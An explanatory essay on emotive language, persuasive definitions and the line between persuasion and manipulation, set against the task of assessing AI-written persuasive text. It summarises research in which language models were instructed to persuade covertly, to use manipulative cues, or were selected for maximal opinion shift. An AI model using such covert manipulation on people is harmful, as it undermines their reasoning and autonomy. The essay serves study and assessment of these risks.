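# Emotive language and manipulation, and how to assess AI-written persuasion for them

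## What emotive language is, and what separates persuasion from manipulation

Emotive language is wording that expresses or arouses an attitude for or against something, beyond the facts it reports. Philosophers and students of rhetoric study it because a change of wording can alter what people feel, believe and do without giving them any further reason. The subject now matters in practice because large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text and can argue for a given view on instruction, write persuasive messages in large numbers. Anyone assessing those messages needs to know what emotive wording adds to a text and when that amounts to manipulation.

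Here is one event, told twice. "The firm dismissed 40 staff." "The firm threw 40 people onto the street."

A reader learns from either sentence that a firm ended the employment of 40 workers. The second adds a condemnation of the firm, a picture of people with nowhere to go, and a hint of further facts, perhaps that the firm gave no notice or severance pay. The condemnation is not a reason to think the firm acted badly, because it only asserts that conclusion without support. The hinted facts, if true, would be a reason, and they would count just as much if stated in neutral language. But the speaker has not quite stated them. If a manager replies that all 40 received six months' pay, the speaker can answer that "onto the street" was a figure of speech.

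### The basic terms

A word's *descriptive meaning* is what a speaker uses it to say about how things are. Its *emotive meaning* is its tendency to express or arouse a favourable or unfavourable attitude. "Government" and "regime" can refer to the same ministers, but most people who choose "regime" disapprove of them. A *loaded word* has strong emotive meaning and is used where a less charged word would refer to the same thing, such as "regime" for an elected cabinet. A *euphemism* softens something unwelcome, as in "The firm let 40 staff go." Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration of how word choice can convey anything from approval to contempt on BBC radio in 1948, when he conjugated stubbornness like a verb: "I am firm, you are obstinate, he is a pig-headed fool."

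*Framing* is wider. It means presenting the same facts or options with one wording or emphasis rather than another, and it needs no loaded words. "The firm dismissed 40 of its 400 staff" and "The firm kept 360 of its 400 staff" report the same facts but direct attention to different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) cites some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the risk is the same. Some defenders of deliberate framing argue that a surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, so choosing the more effective way cannot be manipulative. Against this, the same entry offers the comparison of a passenger on a packed train, who cannot help bumping into people but is not excused if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

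An *independent reason* is a consideration that still supports the conclusion when restated in plain words. "The firm had promised in writing that nobody would lose their job" is an independent reason to criticise the dismissals, because its force doesn't depend on its wording. A reader can also check whether it is true.

Emotive words are only one way to stir feeling. A campaigner could use flat language to tell the story of one of the 40 dismissed workers, a machinist who lost her job in the week her mortgage payment was due, and readers would still feel for her. A photograph could do the same without words. Paraphrasing helps to tell these cases apart. Replacing "threw onto the street" with "dismissed" removes most of the emotional effect, but the machinist's story keeps most of its effect in plainer words because the effect comes from the events. The story also gives information, though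 one case may be a poor guide to the other 39.

An appeal to feeling is not suspect in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. Asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do, a common way to apply the Golden Rule, is not obviously manipulative either.

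### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) describes two people who want money from a woman called Valerie. Cody threatens to kill her if she doesn't hand it over. This is coercion, which works by making every option but one unbearable. Rick, who works for a charity, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. This is *rational persuasion*, which influences people by offering reasons and evidence they can examine. Valerie can ask Rick where the money goes and decide that his reasons are weak.

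*Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief. Todd borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk. Todd adds that the man's motive might be a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk.

*Manipulation* can be loosely defined as influence thought suspect because of how it works on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices. Suppose Irving fails to persuade Tonya with reasons to do what he wants, so he tries to make her feel guilty for preferring something else. He has stopped offering reasons, though he has not threatened her with force and need not have told her anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among ten everyday tactics, alongside nagging, peer pressure and heightening someone's fear of one option. Most people would call it manipulation and mean the word as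 a criticism. But the judgement can depend on details, and the loose definition leaves room for dispute. If what Tonya prefers to do is seriously wrong, for example, guilt may be exactly what she ought to feel.

Researchers who measure manipulation by AI have had to adopt firmer definitions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful part of it, in which the influencer deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The two definitions can classify Tonya's case differently, because she may fully understand that Irving is using her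 guilt to influence her, which would rule out manipulation under the second definition but could still count under the first.

Researchers also disagree about whether lying is always manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Todd doubts that the man who misdirects travellers at the fork manipulates them, because he relies only on people's general habit of trusting directions, not on any particular insight into these travellers. A false statistic in plain prose, written to mislead, is therefore manipulative on Akbulut and colleagues' view but may be only a lie on Todd's. When studying wording, it is safer to treat lying and manipulation separately, because an accurate text can be heavily loaded and a false one can contain no emotive words.

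### How a language model comes to write persuasive text

A person or company sets the goal by writing an instruction, often in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the other party usually does not see. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue with British adults over 707 political issues. Their basic instruction was only "Be as persuasive as you can." Their other instructions each specified a strategy. One asked for plenty of facts and evidence, another asked for personal experiences and compelling narratives, and a third told the model to show that people similar to the user already agreed. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal. In one condition, they also told it to use manipulative cues, which are listed features of a message,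 such as an appeal to guilt, that raters count as signs of manipulation. In another, they let the model choose its means but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

A single line telling a model who it is can change how persuasive its paraphrase sounds, even when the instructions do not mention persuasion. For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) collected 2,697 pairs of short texts, each an original and a model's rewrite, and had three people judge which of the two used more persuasive language and by how much. They trained a scoring program on these judgements and applied it to rewrites of 200 new texts. All five models toned the language down when they were told only that they were helpful assistants and asked simply to paraphrase. When the researchers told one of them, LLaMA3, that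 it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, the same request typically produced text that sounded more persuasive than the original, and much more persuasive than when they told it that it was a journalist for a scientific magazine. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the scores measure only how persuasive a text sounds to readers, since the study did not test whether the texts persuade anyone.

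Developers train a model on a very large amount of text and then adjust it to give the kind of answers they want, a stage known as post-training. Anyone with enough data can use post-training to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. They then had the first model draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This procedure selects replies by their predicted effect on opinion, so nobody decides whether they should be emotional or dry.

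Ordinary training probably also affects how models persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models on everyday topics and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they labelled. Their list of techniques includes logical appeal and encouragement, which are hard to avoid when giving advice, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The differences between models are more informative. Qwen3 made positive emotional appeals 11.1 percentage points more often than the overall rate, while Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded the overall rate for logical appeals by 9.2 points. Techniques also varied by topic, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health, against 19.6% overall. Since the models faced the same topics and the same kinds of simulated user, the differences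 between them probably come from how their developers trained them.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer models trained to follow instructions write news text with a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than human journalists or older models without such training. The newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that this training alone caused the narrowing. If the pattern holds for persuasive writing, the stylistic habits of a developer's models, whether loaded or plain, will recur across many messages.

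### Why this raises a question of assessment

The simplest difficulty in assessing AI-written persuasion is the amount of it. The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues alone produced 668,823 model messages, in which an LLM counted 466,769 checkable claims. Two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 of the messages to see whether they agreed with the LLM's counts and accuracy ratings. Poungpeth and colleagues similarly had two people label 53 replies and a model label the rest. Human readers can therefore audit a method of assessment, but they cannot read everything it is applied to. A test for manipulation has to be explicit enough for a program to carry out, and many of the judgements that people make about Irving and Tonya are not that explicit.

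The other difficulty is establishing intention. When a columnist writes that a firm threw people onto the street, a critic can ask what she meant, whether she knew about the severance pay and why she chose those words. With a model's text, it is less clear whom to ask. The person who wrote the instruction had a goal but may never have seen the sentence. The developers influenced the style without knowing that the topic would come up. The critic can ask the model, but its reply may not describe how it produced the sentence. Several philosophers define manipulation as intentional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the options for a system that has no intentions: drop the requirement, deny that the system manipulates, speak of manipulation in a looser sense, or look for a lack of care in the system or its designers. Whichever option the critic chooses, the available evidence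 is usually the text, sometimes the instruction behind it, and, if someone has run an experiment, a record of what readers did next.

What to look for in that evidence depends on which of four accounts one accepts. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson, writing in the 1930s and 1940s, held that emotive words influence attitudes causally, without supplying reasons. Other writers hold that such words carry claims of their own, which the audience accepts though nobody has argued for them. On a third account, a speaker manipulates people by arousing emotions that do not fit the situation, or by influencing them without caring whether the influence shows them any reasons. On the fourth, emotive language is a proper part of argument, which people can use well or badly.

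These accounts differ on five questions, and there is evidence on each. Does changing the wording but not the facts change what people decide? When an AI system changes someone's mind, how much of the change comes from emotional wording and how much from information? Can a person or a program recognise loaded language from the text? Is there a neutral wording to compare a charged one with, given that even "dismissed" may suggest to some readers that the 40 had done something wrong? Should an assessor judge the attempt to manipulate, or its effect on readers?

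## The view that emotive words act as causes rather than reasons

Charles Stevenson came to philosophy from literature and music, and their power to move people remained central to his work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. He became a leading defender of emotivism, the theory that people use moral language mainly to express their attitudes and influence those of others. On this view, someone who tells a man that he ought not to steal is trying to make him disapprove of stealing, as well as informing him that other people do. Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) compares reporting attitudes to describing a desert, and changing them to irrigating it. He wrote mainly about moral words such as "good" and "unjust", but his account of how they work applies to any loaded word.

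### Emotive meaning as a disposition

Stevenson held that a word's emotive meaning is a tendency that arises from the history of the word's use. The tendency can exist even when it is having no effect, just as sugar is soluble while dry. "Regime" keeps its emotive meaning even when a bored student reads it and feels nothing. Such tendencies are also hard to change at will. Stevenson pointed out that it would be difficult to express merriment by saying "alas".

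Stevenson kept this tendency separate from the speaker's purpose. In his example, a man talking in company refers to Miss Jones, aged 59, as an "old maid". He intends only to describe her, but she thinks he is encouraging the others to despise her. Stevenson suggested that "elderly spinster" would have given the same description with less risk of offence. The distinction helps in assessing a language model's text, because an assessor can judge a word's emotive charge without first settling what anyone meant by it. Many readers today would find "spinster" nearly as unkind as "old maid", which fits the theory, because the word's charge has kept changing with use since 1937.

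### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Two people disagree in belief when their views cannot both be true and neither will leave the other's view unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one favours something the other does not, and neither will leave the other's attitude unchallenged. Stevenson used the word "interest" in the 1930s for what he later called "attitude". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from his main book, *Ethics and Language* (1944). John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

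Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In *Facts and Values* (1963), Stevenson describes a union that says workers ought to earn more and a company that says they ought not. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living or what the company can afford, but their attitudes to the pay rise determine which beliefs matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant. Stevenson's explanation is that the fact is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to the present claim. The argument ends once the company favours the rise, even if the two sides still disagree about living costs.

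Rational methods change an attitude by changing a belief. For example, a director who wants to keep experienced staff will favour a pay rise more strongly once he learns that it would stop them from leaving. Persuasive methods, in Stevenson's sense, work on the attitude more directly, through emotive words, tone of voice, gesture, metaphor or moving oratory.

Both methods are causal on this account, so reasons are causes too. Stevenson did not think that the reasons people give for a moral judgement prove it. He compared them to the remark "We'll catch cold" after the request "Close the door". The remark may get the door closed, but it isn't evidence for the request. A reason differs from a loaded word in that it states something true or false, and it moves people because they believe it.

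If a belief is relevant whenever it is likely to change an attitude, the fact that most of the 40 dismissed workers were immigrants is relevant for a listener who dislikes immigrants. Most people would say that this fact influences him without giving him any reason to approve of the dismissals. Stevenson's distinction can separate the effect of a word's emotive charge from the effect of a fact, but it can't separate a good reason from a prejudice.

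### Persuasive definitions and quasi-definitions

Stevenson's best-known application of the theory is the *persuasive definition*. It redirects people's attitudes by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotive meaning much the same. Speakers may do this consciously or unconsciously. His 1938 essay on the subject explains it using an invented community and its word "culture".

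At first "cultured" meant only "widely read and acquainted with the arts". People came to admire these qualities, and those who lacked them spoke of culture with awe. After years of this, the word itself aroused admiration. Introducing a speaker as "a man of culture" won him more admiration than listing his reading, although the two descriptions meant the same. The word also became vaguer, because people began to call a man cultured as a compliment when he had only some of the qualities, until it was unclear whether he had to know about the arts.

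Then a member of the community who cared little for reading in itself, but a great deal for imaginative sensitivity, announced that imaginative sensitivity was the true meaning of "culture". Nobody had used the word in exactly that sense before. If his neighbours accepted the definition, they would start to shift some of their admiration from reading to sensitivity. Stevenson thought that the vagueness of the old meaning helped, because the change seemed natural and the hearers didn't notice the influence. The new definition would also stay in their habits of speech, helping the change last.

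The words "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition. Stevenson quotes a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Eyeless in Gaza* who mocks the brewers' idea of "true temperance", which means claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. But Stevenson did not count every redefinition as persuasive. A scientist who introduces a technical term also directs attention to something, but if she only wants to draw a distinction, she will let her readers use another word for it. Someone who defines "true culture" needs the word "culture" because it evokes admiration.

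The converse device changes a word's emotive meaning but not its descriptive meaning. The man who valued sensitivity could have said that culture was "only fool's gold" and sensitivity "the true metal". "Culture" would still have meant reading and the arts, but it would have sounded second-rate. Stevenson didn't name this device in the 1938 essay, but in *Ethics and Language* he called it a *quasi-definition*. *Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) cites his example of a speaker who explains "blackguard" as the most interesting sort of person, one who does not live within the narrow limits of virtue. This turns the word into a compliment, though it still applies to the same people.

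The firm could use both devices in a letter to the 40 dismissed workers. If it writes that true loyalty to staff means telling them honestly when there is no work left, it offers a persuasive definition of "loyalty". If it describes redundancy as a fresh start, it keeps the descriptive meaning of "redundancy" and tries to make the word sound welcome.

### The case for the theory

The best argument for Stevenson is that a word can make two people's attitudes differ even when they agree on every fact. The CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* gives a later version of the culture example, in which two people discuss a mutual friend. One mentions the friend's poor education, limited conversation and lack of literary references, and concludes that he has no culture. The other mentions his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and concludes that he has a deeper culture than many people.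 Both could have known all of this from the start. In that case, if the first speaker accepts the other's use of "culture" and begins to admire the friend more, a new fact about the friend cannot explain the change.

Stevenson gave a similar example with the word "just", using letters to stand for a law's consequences. Suppose one man calls a law just if it raises output and relieves the poor, while another calls it just if it relieves the poor and respects existing contracts. They establish that the law raises output, relieves the poor and breaks contracts. Each man's statement is true in his own sense of "just", but the first still praises the law and the second still condemns it.

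Further inquiry may show the second man that keeping those contracts has consequences he dislikes, and he may then give up his definition. If it doesn't settle the matter, Stevenson thought that only exhortation could. He gave a plainer example in 1937, in which a sympathetic man and a cold one have learned all the consequences of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good. The sympathetic man may describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold one comes to share his sympathy.

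These examples strongly support the claim that people can agree on the facts and still differ in attitude. They are much weaker evidence of how often a loaded word changes an attitude, because Stevenson invented them and declined to say whether people who shared all their beliefs would be likely to go on disagreeing. He also made limited claims for loaded words. He thought persuasion seldom works unless the hearers are already about to change their minds, and that emotive impact alone is unlikely to change an attitude permanently. In his view, it usually starts a process that reasons then carry further. That would fit with a single loaded word having a small effect, especially on people whose views are settled.

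### Emotions that respond to facts

Even if an emotion changed someone's attitude, he may still have had a reason to change it. A reader who learns that a firm broke a written promise to its staff may become angry, and the anger may cause her to condemn the firm. But she is angry about the broken promise, which is a reason to condemn the firm whether or not she is angry. If she then learns that the firm never made the promise, her anger will probably fade.

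Stevenson could accept all of this. He said that attitudes often depend on beliefs, and gave the example of a child who no longer wants to touch a live coal once he believes it will burn him. His theory requires only the further claim that words can arouse feelings independently of the beliefs they convey. Someone who reads that the firm threw 40 people onto the street, and stays just as angry after learning about the six months' pay, may be responding to the phrase. But she may instead think that six months' pay is too little, so her anger alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

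The dole example is harder for Stevenson. He stipulates that the cold man already knows all the consequences, so the moving speech can give him no new information. Yet a man can know that thousands of families will go hungry and have little idea of what that is like for them. If the speech makes this vivid to him, his new sympathy may be a better response to facts he already knew. Stevenson wrote that the speech could lead him "to see life through different eyes", but he classed the method as "persuasive, not empirical or rational". Whether the speech gives the man a reason depends on whether his sympathy fits the situation, and we cannot settle that with a theory that sorts influences only by whether they change beliefs.

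### Whether manipulation bypasses reason

If a loaded word can change an attitude without supplying a belief, it is easy to conclude that the word bypasses reason, and many later writers say this of manipulation in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation illustrates the idea's appeal with an imagined subliminal advertisement that makes people want a Coke through a message they never consciously see. Such an advertisement would clearly manipulate people and bypass their reasoning. But real subliminal advertising probably has nothing like this power, and a definition that requires so complete a bypass would exclude every tactic that Irving might use on Tonya. It would also exclude the loaded phrase about the dismissals, because readers can see that phrase and object to it.

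A weaker version requires only that the influence be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits persuasive definitions, which on Stevenson's account work partly because nobody notices them, but it fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, since the target usually knows what is going on.

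Another version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulation, hidden or not, which is far too broad. The encyclopedia's example is dressing up for an interview, which gives the employer little evidence of what the applicant is like on an ordinary day. Stevenson's 1937 essay contains equally innocent cases. A mother tells her children "we all like to be neat" to make it true, and a man tells someone who has made mistakes "Of course you won't make those mistakes any more" to encourage him. Neither offers a reason, but few people would accuse either of manipulation.

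One could widen "reason" so that some appeals to emotion count as rational, but that leaves the original question of which ones do. Other definitions depend on whether the influence does damage. Jason Hanna (2015), for example, suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. On this view the mother is not manipulative, and a loaded word is manipulative only if it makes readers weigh the matter less well than a plainer word would. This standard is more plausible, but an assessor cannot apply it just by finding emotive words in a text.

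### Stevenson's own view of persuasion

In 1937 Stevenson wrote that there was no reason to scorn persuasion, because "it is only by such means that our personalities are able to grow". In 1938 he wrote that to point out persuasion "is not necessarily to condemn it". He applied the same neutrality to uses of language that he disliked. A munitions maker who calls war good uses the word in the same persuasive way as an unselfish man who calls peace the supreme good. Stevenson said that he would willingly join in condemning the munitions maker on another occasion, but that his theory only described how such influence works.

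He did object to persuasion that people mistake for logical analysis. One of his examples is the definition of a "just" wage as the wage that labourers would eventually get in a perfect market. Anyone who accepts this definition has taken a side in a dispute about pay, even though it sounds like detached economics. He also thought that people could use persuasive definitions too early. Some philosophers of his time dismissed metaphysics as "nonsense", and he wanted them first to examine closely how it differs from science. If that inquiry turned people against metaphysics, the word "nonsense" could then help to reinforce their attitude.

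Macagno and Walton observe that Stevenson does not distinguish manipulative redefinitions from permissible ones, and he gives no rule for telling them apart. His complaints about disguise and haste could be the start of one, but by those standards an open, well-informed appeal could be acceptable even if it were highly emotional.

### Removing the charge

The theory suggests testing a text by removing its emotive charge and seeing what support for the conclusion remains. The assessor replaces a loaded word with a plainer one that has the same descriptive meaning. If the text uses a persuasive definition, she replaces the contested word with the description the speaker has attached to it. "He has true culture" becomes "he is imaginative and sensitive", and readers can then decide how much they admire those qualities. The firm's letter about loyalty becomes a statement that the firm told its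 staff honestly when the work ran out, which may be to its credit but no longer suggests that the firm stood by them.

An assessor has to apply the test to the support for a conclusion, not the conclusion itself. Stevenson held that "good" has no exact equivalent without emotive meaning, so trying to neutralise "the firm acted badly" would remove the judgement along with the emotive meaning. She should leave that sentence as it is and examine the support the writer offers for it. If a campaigner's article still reports a broken promise after the loaded words are removed, readers have a reason to agree that doesn't depend on those words. If no support remains, the article relied on persuasion in Stevenson's sense. Showing that it was also manipulative would take a further argument that Stevenson did not supply.

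The method also assumes that an editor can remove a phrase's emotive charge without removing information. Stevenson thought that "old maid" and "elderly spinster" differed only in emotive meaning. But changing "threw 40 people onto the street" to "dismissed 40 people" removes a hint about notice and severance pay. Macagno and Walton, who analyse persuasive definitions as implicit arguments, would expect such a change to lose information even where Stevenson saw only a change of feeling.

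## The view that emotive words carry claims nobody has argued for

If replacing "threw onto the street" with "dismissed" loses information, the loaded phrase must have conveyed a claim as well as a feeling. Logicians have suspected for centuries that emotive words do this. On their view, a speaker who uses such a word commits to a claim that may be false, and the audience may accept it without being given a reason.

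### Incidental ideas and question-begging names

The *Port-Royal Logic*, a 1662 textbook by the French theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, distinguished a word's principal meaning from the "incidental ideas" it also brings to mind. *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2019) quotes their example, "You lied about it." Its principal meaning is only that the other person knows that the opposite of what he said is true. In ordinary use it also expresses contempt, which is why people take offence at it. Arnauld and Nicole thought that we take in such ideas without realising it. Some become attached to the word itself because nearly everyone who uses it brings them to mind. This is why one expression can be polite and another insulting even though they have the same principal meaning.

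Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824) that a speaker can beg the question, or assume what they are supposed to be proving, with a single name. He called such names "question-begging appellatives". Anyone who uses a name of praise or blame when making a statement about a thing also implies that the thing deserves the praise or blame, and this second claim usually needs proof. For example, a speaker who offers to list "some disadvantages of the immoral policy of legalized gambling" has assumed that the policy is wrong before giving any disadvantages.

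Gary Curtis, who writes about fallacies, argues in a review of the book *Emotive Language in Argumentation* (Curtis, 2014) that a loaded name begs the question only when someone uses it in place of reasons they are supposed to give. A judge can call a man a murderer at sentencing because a jury has already convicted him, but a prosecutor who does so in her opening speech is assuming what she has yet to prove.

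### Reconstructing "He is a traitor"

The linguist Fabrizio Macagno and the philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote the book that Curtis reviewed, have worked out this view in the most detail. They use *argumentation schemes*, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning. Most are weaker than deduction, making a conclusion reasonable to accept only until someone gives a good reason against it.

Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, apply the schemes to a man called Bob, whom a speaker calls a traitor because he betrayed his friends' trust. They reconstruct the steps from what Bob did to a decision about him roughly as follows:

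1. Bob betrayed his friends' trust.
2. Anyone who betrays another person's trust, or is false to a duty, is a traitor.
3. So Bob is a traitor.
4. Traitors are bad.
5. So Bob is bad.
6. Anyone who trusts a traitor risks betrayal, which is undesirable.
7. So nobody should trust Bob.

Steps 1 to 3 are an argument from classification, which places a thing in a category because it has a certain property and anything with that property belongs in the category. Steps 4 and 5 apply a value to the category. An argument from values then turns that judgement into a reason for action. If Bob is bad by a standard the hearer accepts, she has a reason to give up any plan that depends on approving of him, such as voting for him. Steps 6 and 7 add an argument from consequences.

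Someone who says only "He is a traitor" states step 3 and leaves the hearer to supply the rest. On this analysis, the word's descriptive meaning lies in the argument that classifies Bob as a traitor, and its emotive meaning in the inference from that classification to a judgement of him. Macagno and Walton therefore treat emotive meaning as a conclusion whose premises a critic can examine, whereas Stevenson treated it as a tendency to produce a response.

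The premises come from what Aristotle called *endoxa*, opinions that everyone, most people or the wise accept. Macagno and Walton include definitions among them. If someone called Bob a traitor because he did badly at school, no reasonable hearer would agree, since hardly anyone uses the word that way. Values vary more between audiences. In 2008 Macagno and Walton analysed the accusation "You are a heretic!", which counts against a person only if heretics are bad. An inquisitor would have accepted that premise, but many people today would not, and might even take the word as a compliment.

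This analysis can also separate disputes about definitions from disputes about values, which can look alike. The two people who disagreed about whether their unschooled friend was cultured both admired culture, but differed over what counts as having it. The speaker who praised blackguards agreed with everyone else about who the blackguards were, so that dispute was over whether virtue is better than originality.

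Macagno and Rossi (2021), in *Inferential Patterns of Emotive Meaning*, add an argument against Stevenson that they take from the philosopher Peter Geach. A father tells his son that tormenting the cat is bad, and that if an act is bad, getting his little brother to do it is bad too. The boy can conclude that he mustn't get his brother to torment the cat. The father condemns nothing in the sentence with "if", so "bad" doesn't express his disapproval of any act there. Yet the conclusion follows only if "bad" means the same in that sentence as in the remark about the cat. This is easy to explain if the word contributes something that can serve as a premise, but hard to explain if its function is to express or arouse an attitude. Later emotivists have offered replies, but these required adding a good deal to Stevenson's theory.

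### Presupposition and the burden of proof

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. "Have you stopped using drugs?" presupposes that the person used them, and he concedes this whether he answers yes or no. Lawyers call such a question loaded. Macagno and Walton also call a word loaded when using it takes for granted something the hearer has not accepted. Their example is a prosecutor who tells the court, "This criminal is charged with the most vicious crime known to humanity", when the defendant has no convictions. Calling him a criminal takes for granted something the trial is supposed to establish.

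Whether a sentence asserts an accusation or takes it for granted can depend on where the emotive word appears. "Bob is a traitor" asserts that Bob betrayed someone, and anyone who answers "No, he isn't" denies it. "This traitor wants your vote" takes the betrayal for granted, and the answer "No, he doesn't" leaves it unchallenged. Both sentences also assume that traitors are bad, which neither answer disputes. So Macagno and Walton's account applies to the accusation mainly when the word is part of a phrase that refers to Bob, but it applies to the value judgement almost everywhere.

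A person who makes a claim normally has to support it if asked. But a presupposed claim stands unless the hearer notices it and objects, so the burden shifts from the speaker to the hearer. *The Acts of Defining*, a chapter in Macagno and Walton's 2014 book, explains that a name rests on a factual premise and a definition, and that a speaker can conceal either the facts or the controversy about the definition. Another chapter, *What Our Words Hide*, treats the unstated definition as the most powerful kind in a dispute, because the hearer must reconstruct it before she can disagree with it.

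Once she objects, the burden returns to the speaker. Macagno and Walton quote an exchange in which Barry Lynn, of Americans United, complained that the head of a government agency was holding "a daily religious ritual". The other speaker, Matthews, broke in with "ritual--loaded term". Lynn replied "Oh, sure", and called it a prayer session instead. He had to give up the word, but he could still make his complaint in plainer language, because a supporter of secular government can also object to a prayer session in a government office.

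This remedy works only if someone objects. Macagno and Rossi discuss a speech from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign in which he called many journalists "lying, disgusting people". On their reading, he gave no reason for "lying" and spoke as if he had already justified it. Few people at a rally will interrupt to ask for a reason, and a newspaper reader can't, but someone talking to a chatbot can ask why it called a government a "regime".

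Bland words can convey unargued claims too. Macagno and Walton take an example from George Orwell, who wrote in 1946 that governments described imprisonment without trial, shootings and deaths in Arctic labour camps as "elimination of unreliable elements". "Elimination" is general enough to cover killing, but a trusting reader will infer from such a vague word that there were no killings to report. Macagno and Walton explain this using the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that readers usually assume a writer will be as informative as the occasion requires. If someone says that Anna ate some of the chocolates, for example, people infer that she left a few. "The firm let 40 staff go" could mislead in a similar way if the firm had marched them out that morning without pay. How misleading a vague word is depends on the kind of text, since people expect a news report to include the important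 facts but don't expect an advertisement to list a product's faults.

### Critical questions and legitimate uses

Each scheme comes with critical questions that test whether a particular use of it is reasonable. For an argument from classification, Macagno and Walton ask what evidence there is that the thing has the property, or whether there is room for doubt. They also ask whether an accepted definition, a mere description or a stereotype links the property to the name.

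Their 2019 paper applies these questions to "politically correct". If the phrase means avoiding language that could offend people's political sensibilities, it fits a politician who avoids attacking minorities, and many people would think better of her for that. Trump used the phrase as though it meant wasting time and avoiding real problems. A speaker who relies on that meaning can condemn her for the same behaviour. A listener can expose the change in meaning by asking the critical question, accepting that the politician avoids giving offence but asking for evidence that she ignores real problems.

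An argument from values also depends on whether some other value matters more. In a case Macagno and Walton borrow from the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, a diabetic named Hal will die unless he takes insulin from Carla's house without her permission. Someone could call this theft with some justification, but it is far from obvious that Hal should have let himself die. A loaded word can therefore be accurate and still lead to the wrong verdict on what someone did.

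Macagno and Walton conclude that emotive words are often reasonable, and even necessary, when people argue about values, provided the words are open to challenge. Their use becomes fallacious when it interferes with questioning or hides the need for it. One example is the slogan "Right-minded individuals vote for Bob!" It gives no reason to vote for Bob, and anyone who wants to argue against him must first defend her own character. They also cite Vladimir Putin's 2004 statement that terrorists are "bandits" who hide behind political, religious or nationalist slogans. By applying this to the Chechen militants, he ruled out in advance any argument that they had a political aim.

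They accept persuasive definitions on similar terms. The speaker must be ready to defend the definition, keep using the word in the new sense, and leave others free to attack it. He must not present it as what the word already means, because, unlike a dictionary definition, it needs defending. Choosing one of an ambiguous word's existing senses is also easier to justify than giving it a sense that belongs to a different word. They reject the definition of tipping as a gratuity to "an inferior person performing a menial task for a superior person", because it leaves out what people ordinarily understand by tipping and adds the speaker's own judgement.

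These conditions partly supply the rule Stevenson lacked. They would allow a campaigner to write that the firm betrayed its staff if she reported the written promise it broke. They would count against a letter in which the firm announced what "true loyalty" is as though everyone had always known it.

### Perspectives, slurs and dogwhistles

Some philosophers of language think that a loaded word can convey something looser than a premise. In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), Jason Stanley uses linguists' distinction between at-issue content, which a speaker puts forward for others to accept or reject, and not-at-issue content, which enters the conversation as background. In "My neighbour, who used to be a judge, has bought a boat", the purchase is at issue and the neighbour's career is not. Stanley argues that a political word can acquire not-at-issue content through repeated association. His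 best-known example is "welfare" in the United States. News reports often paired the word with pictures of poor Black people in cities, and he thinks it therefore came to convey that Black people are lazy, even in a sentence about budgets.

A claim carried by an emotive word is hard to deny in conversation. Suppose a man says at dinner that the regime has raised the pension age. If his sister answers "That's not true", she seems to be denying the change to pensions, which she knows is real. If she says that it is an elected government, she changes the subject from pensions to vocabulary. He can reply, "Government, then. Do you want to work until you're 70?" He loses nothing by giving up the word, and everyone at the table has already heard it. If she lets it pass and asks when the regime's change takes effect, she has adopted his word. She would also struggle to say exactly what she objects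 to. "Regime" may suggest that the ministers took power unfairly, that they are oppressive, or only that her brother can't stand them, and he can deny meaning any of these.

David Beaver and Stanley go further in *The Politics of Language* (2023) and drop the assumption that what a word carries must be a proposition. They call whatever tends to accompany a word's use its resonances, which include emotions, habits and social identities as well as beliefs. People who share a way of speaking become attuned to these resonances, meaning that they are disposed to think, feel and act in line with them. A speaker can strengthen that attunement without asserting anything a critic could contradict.

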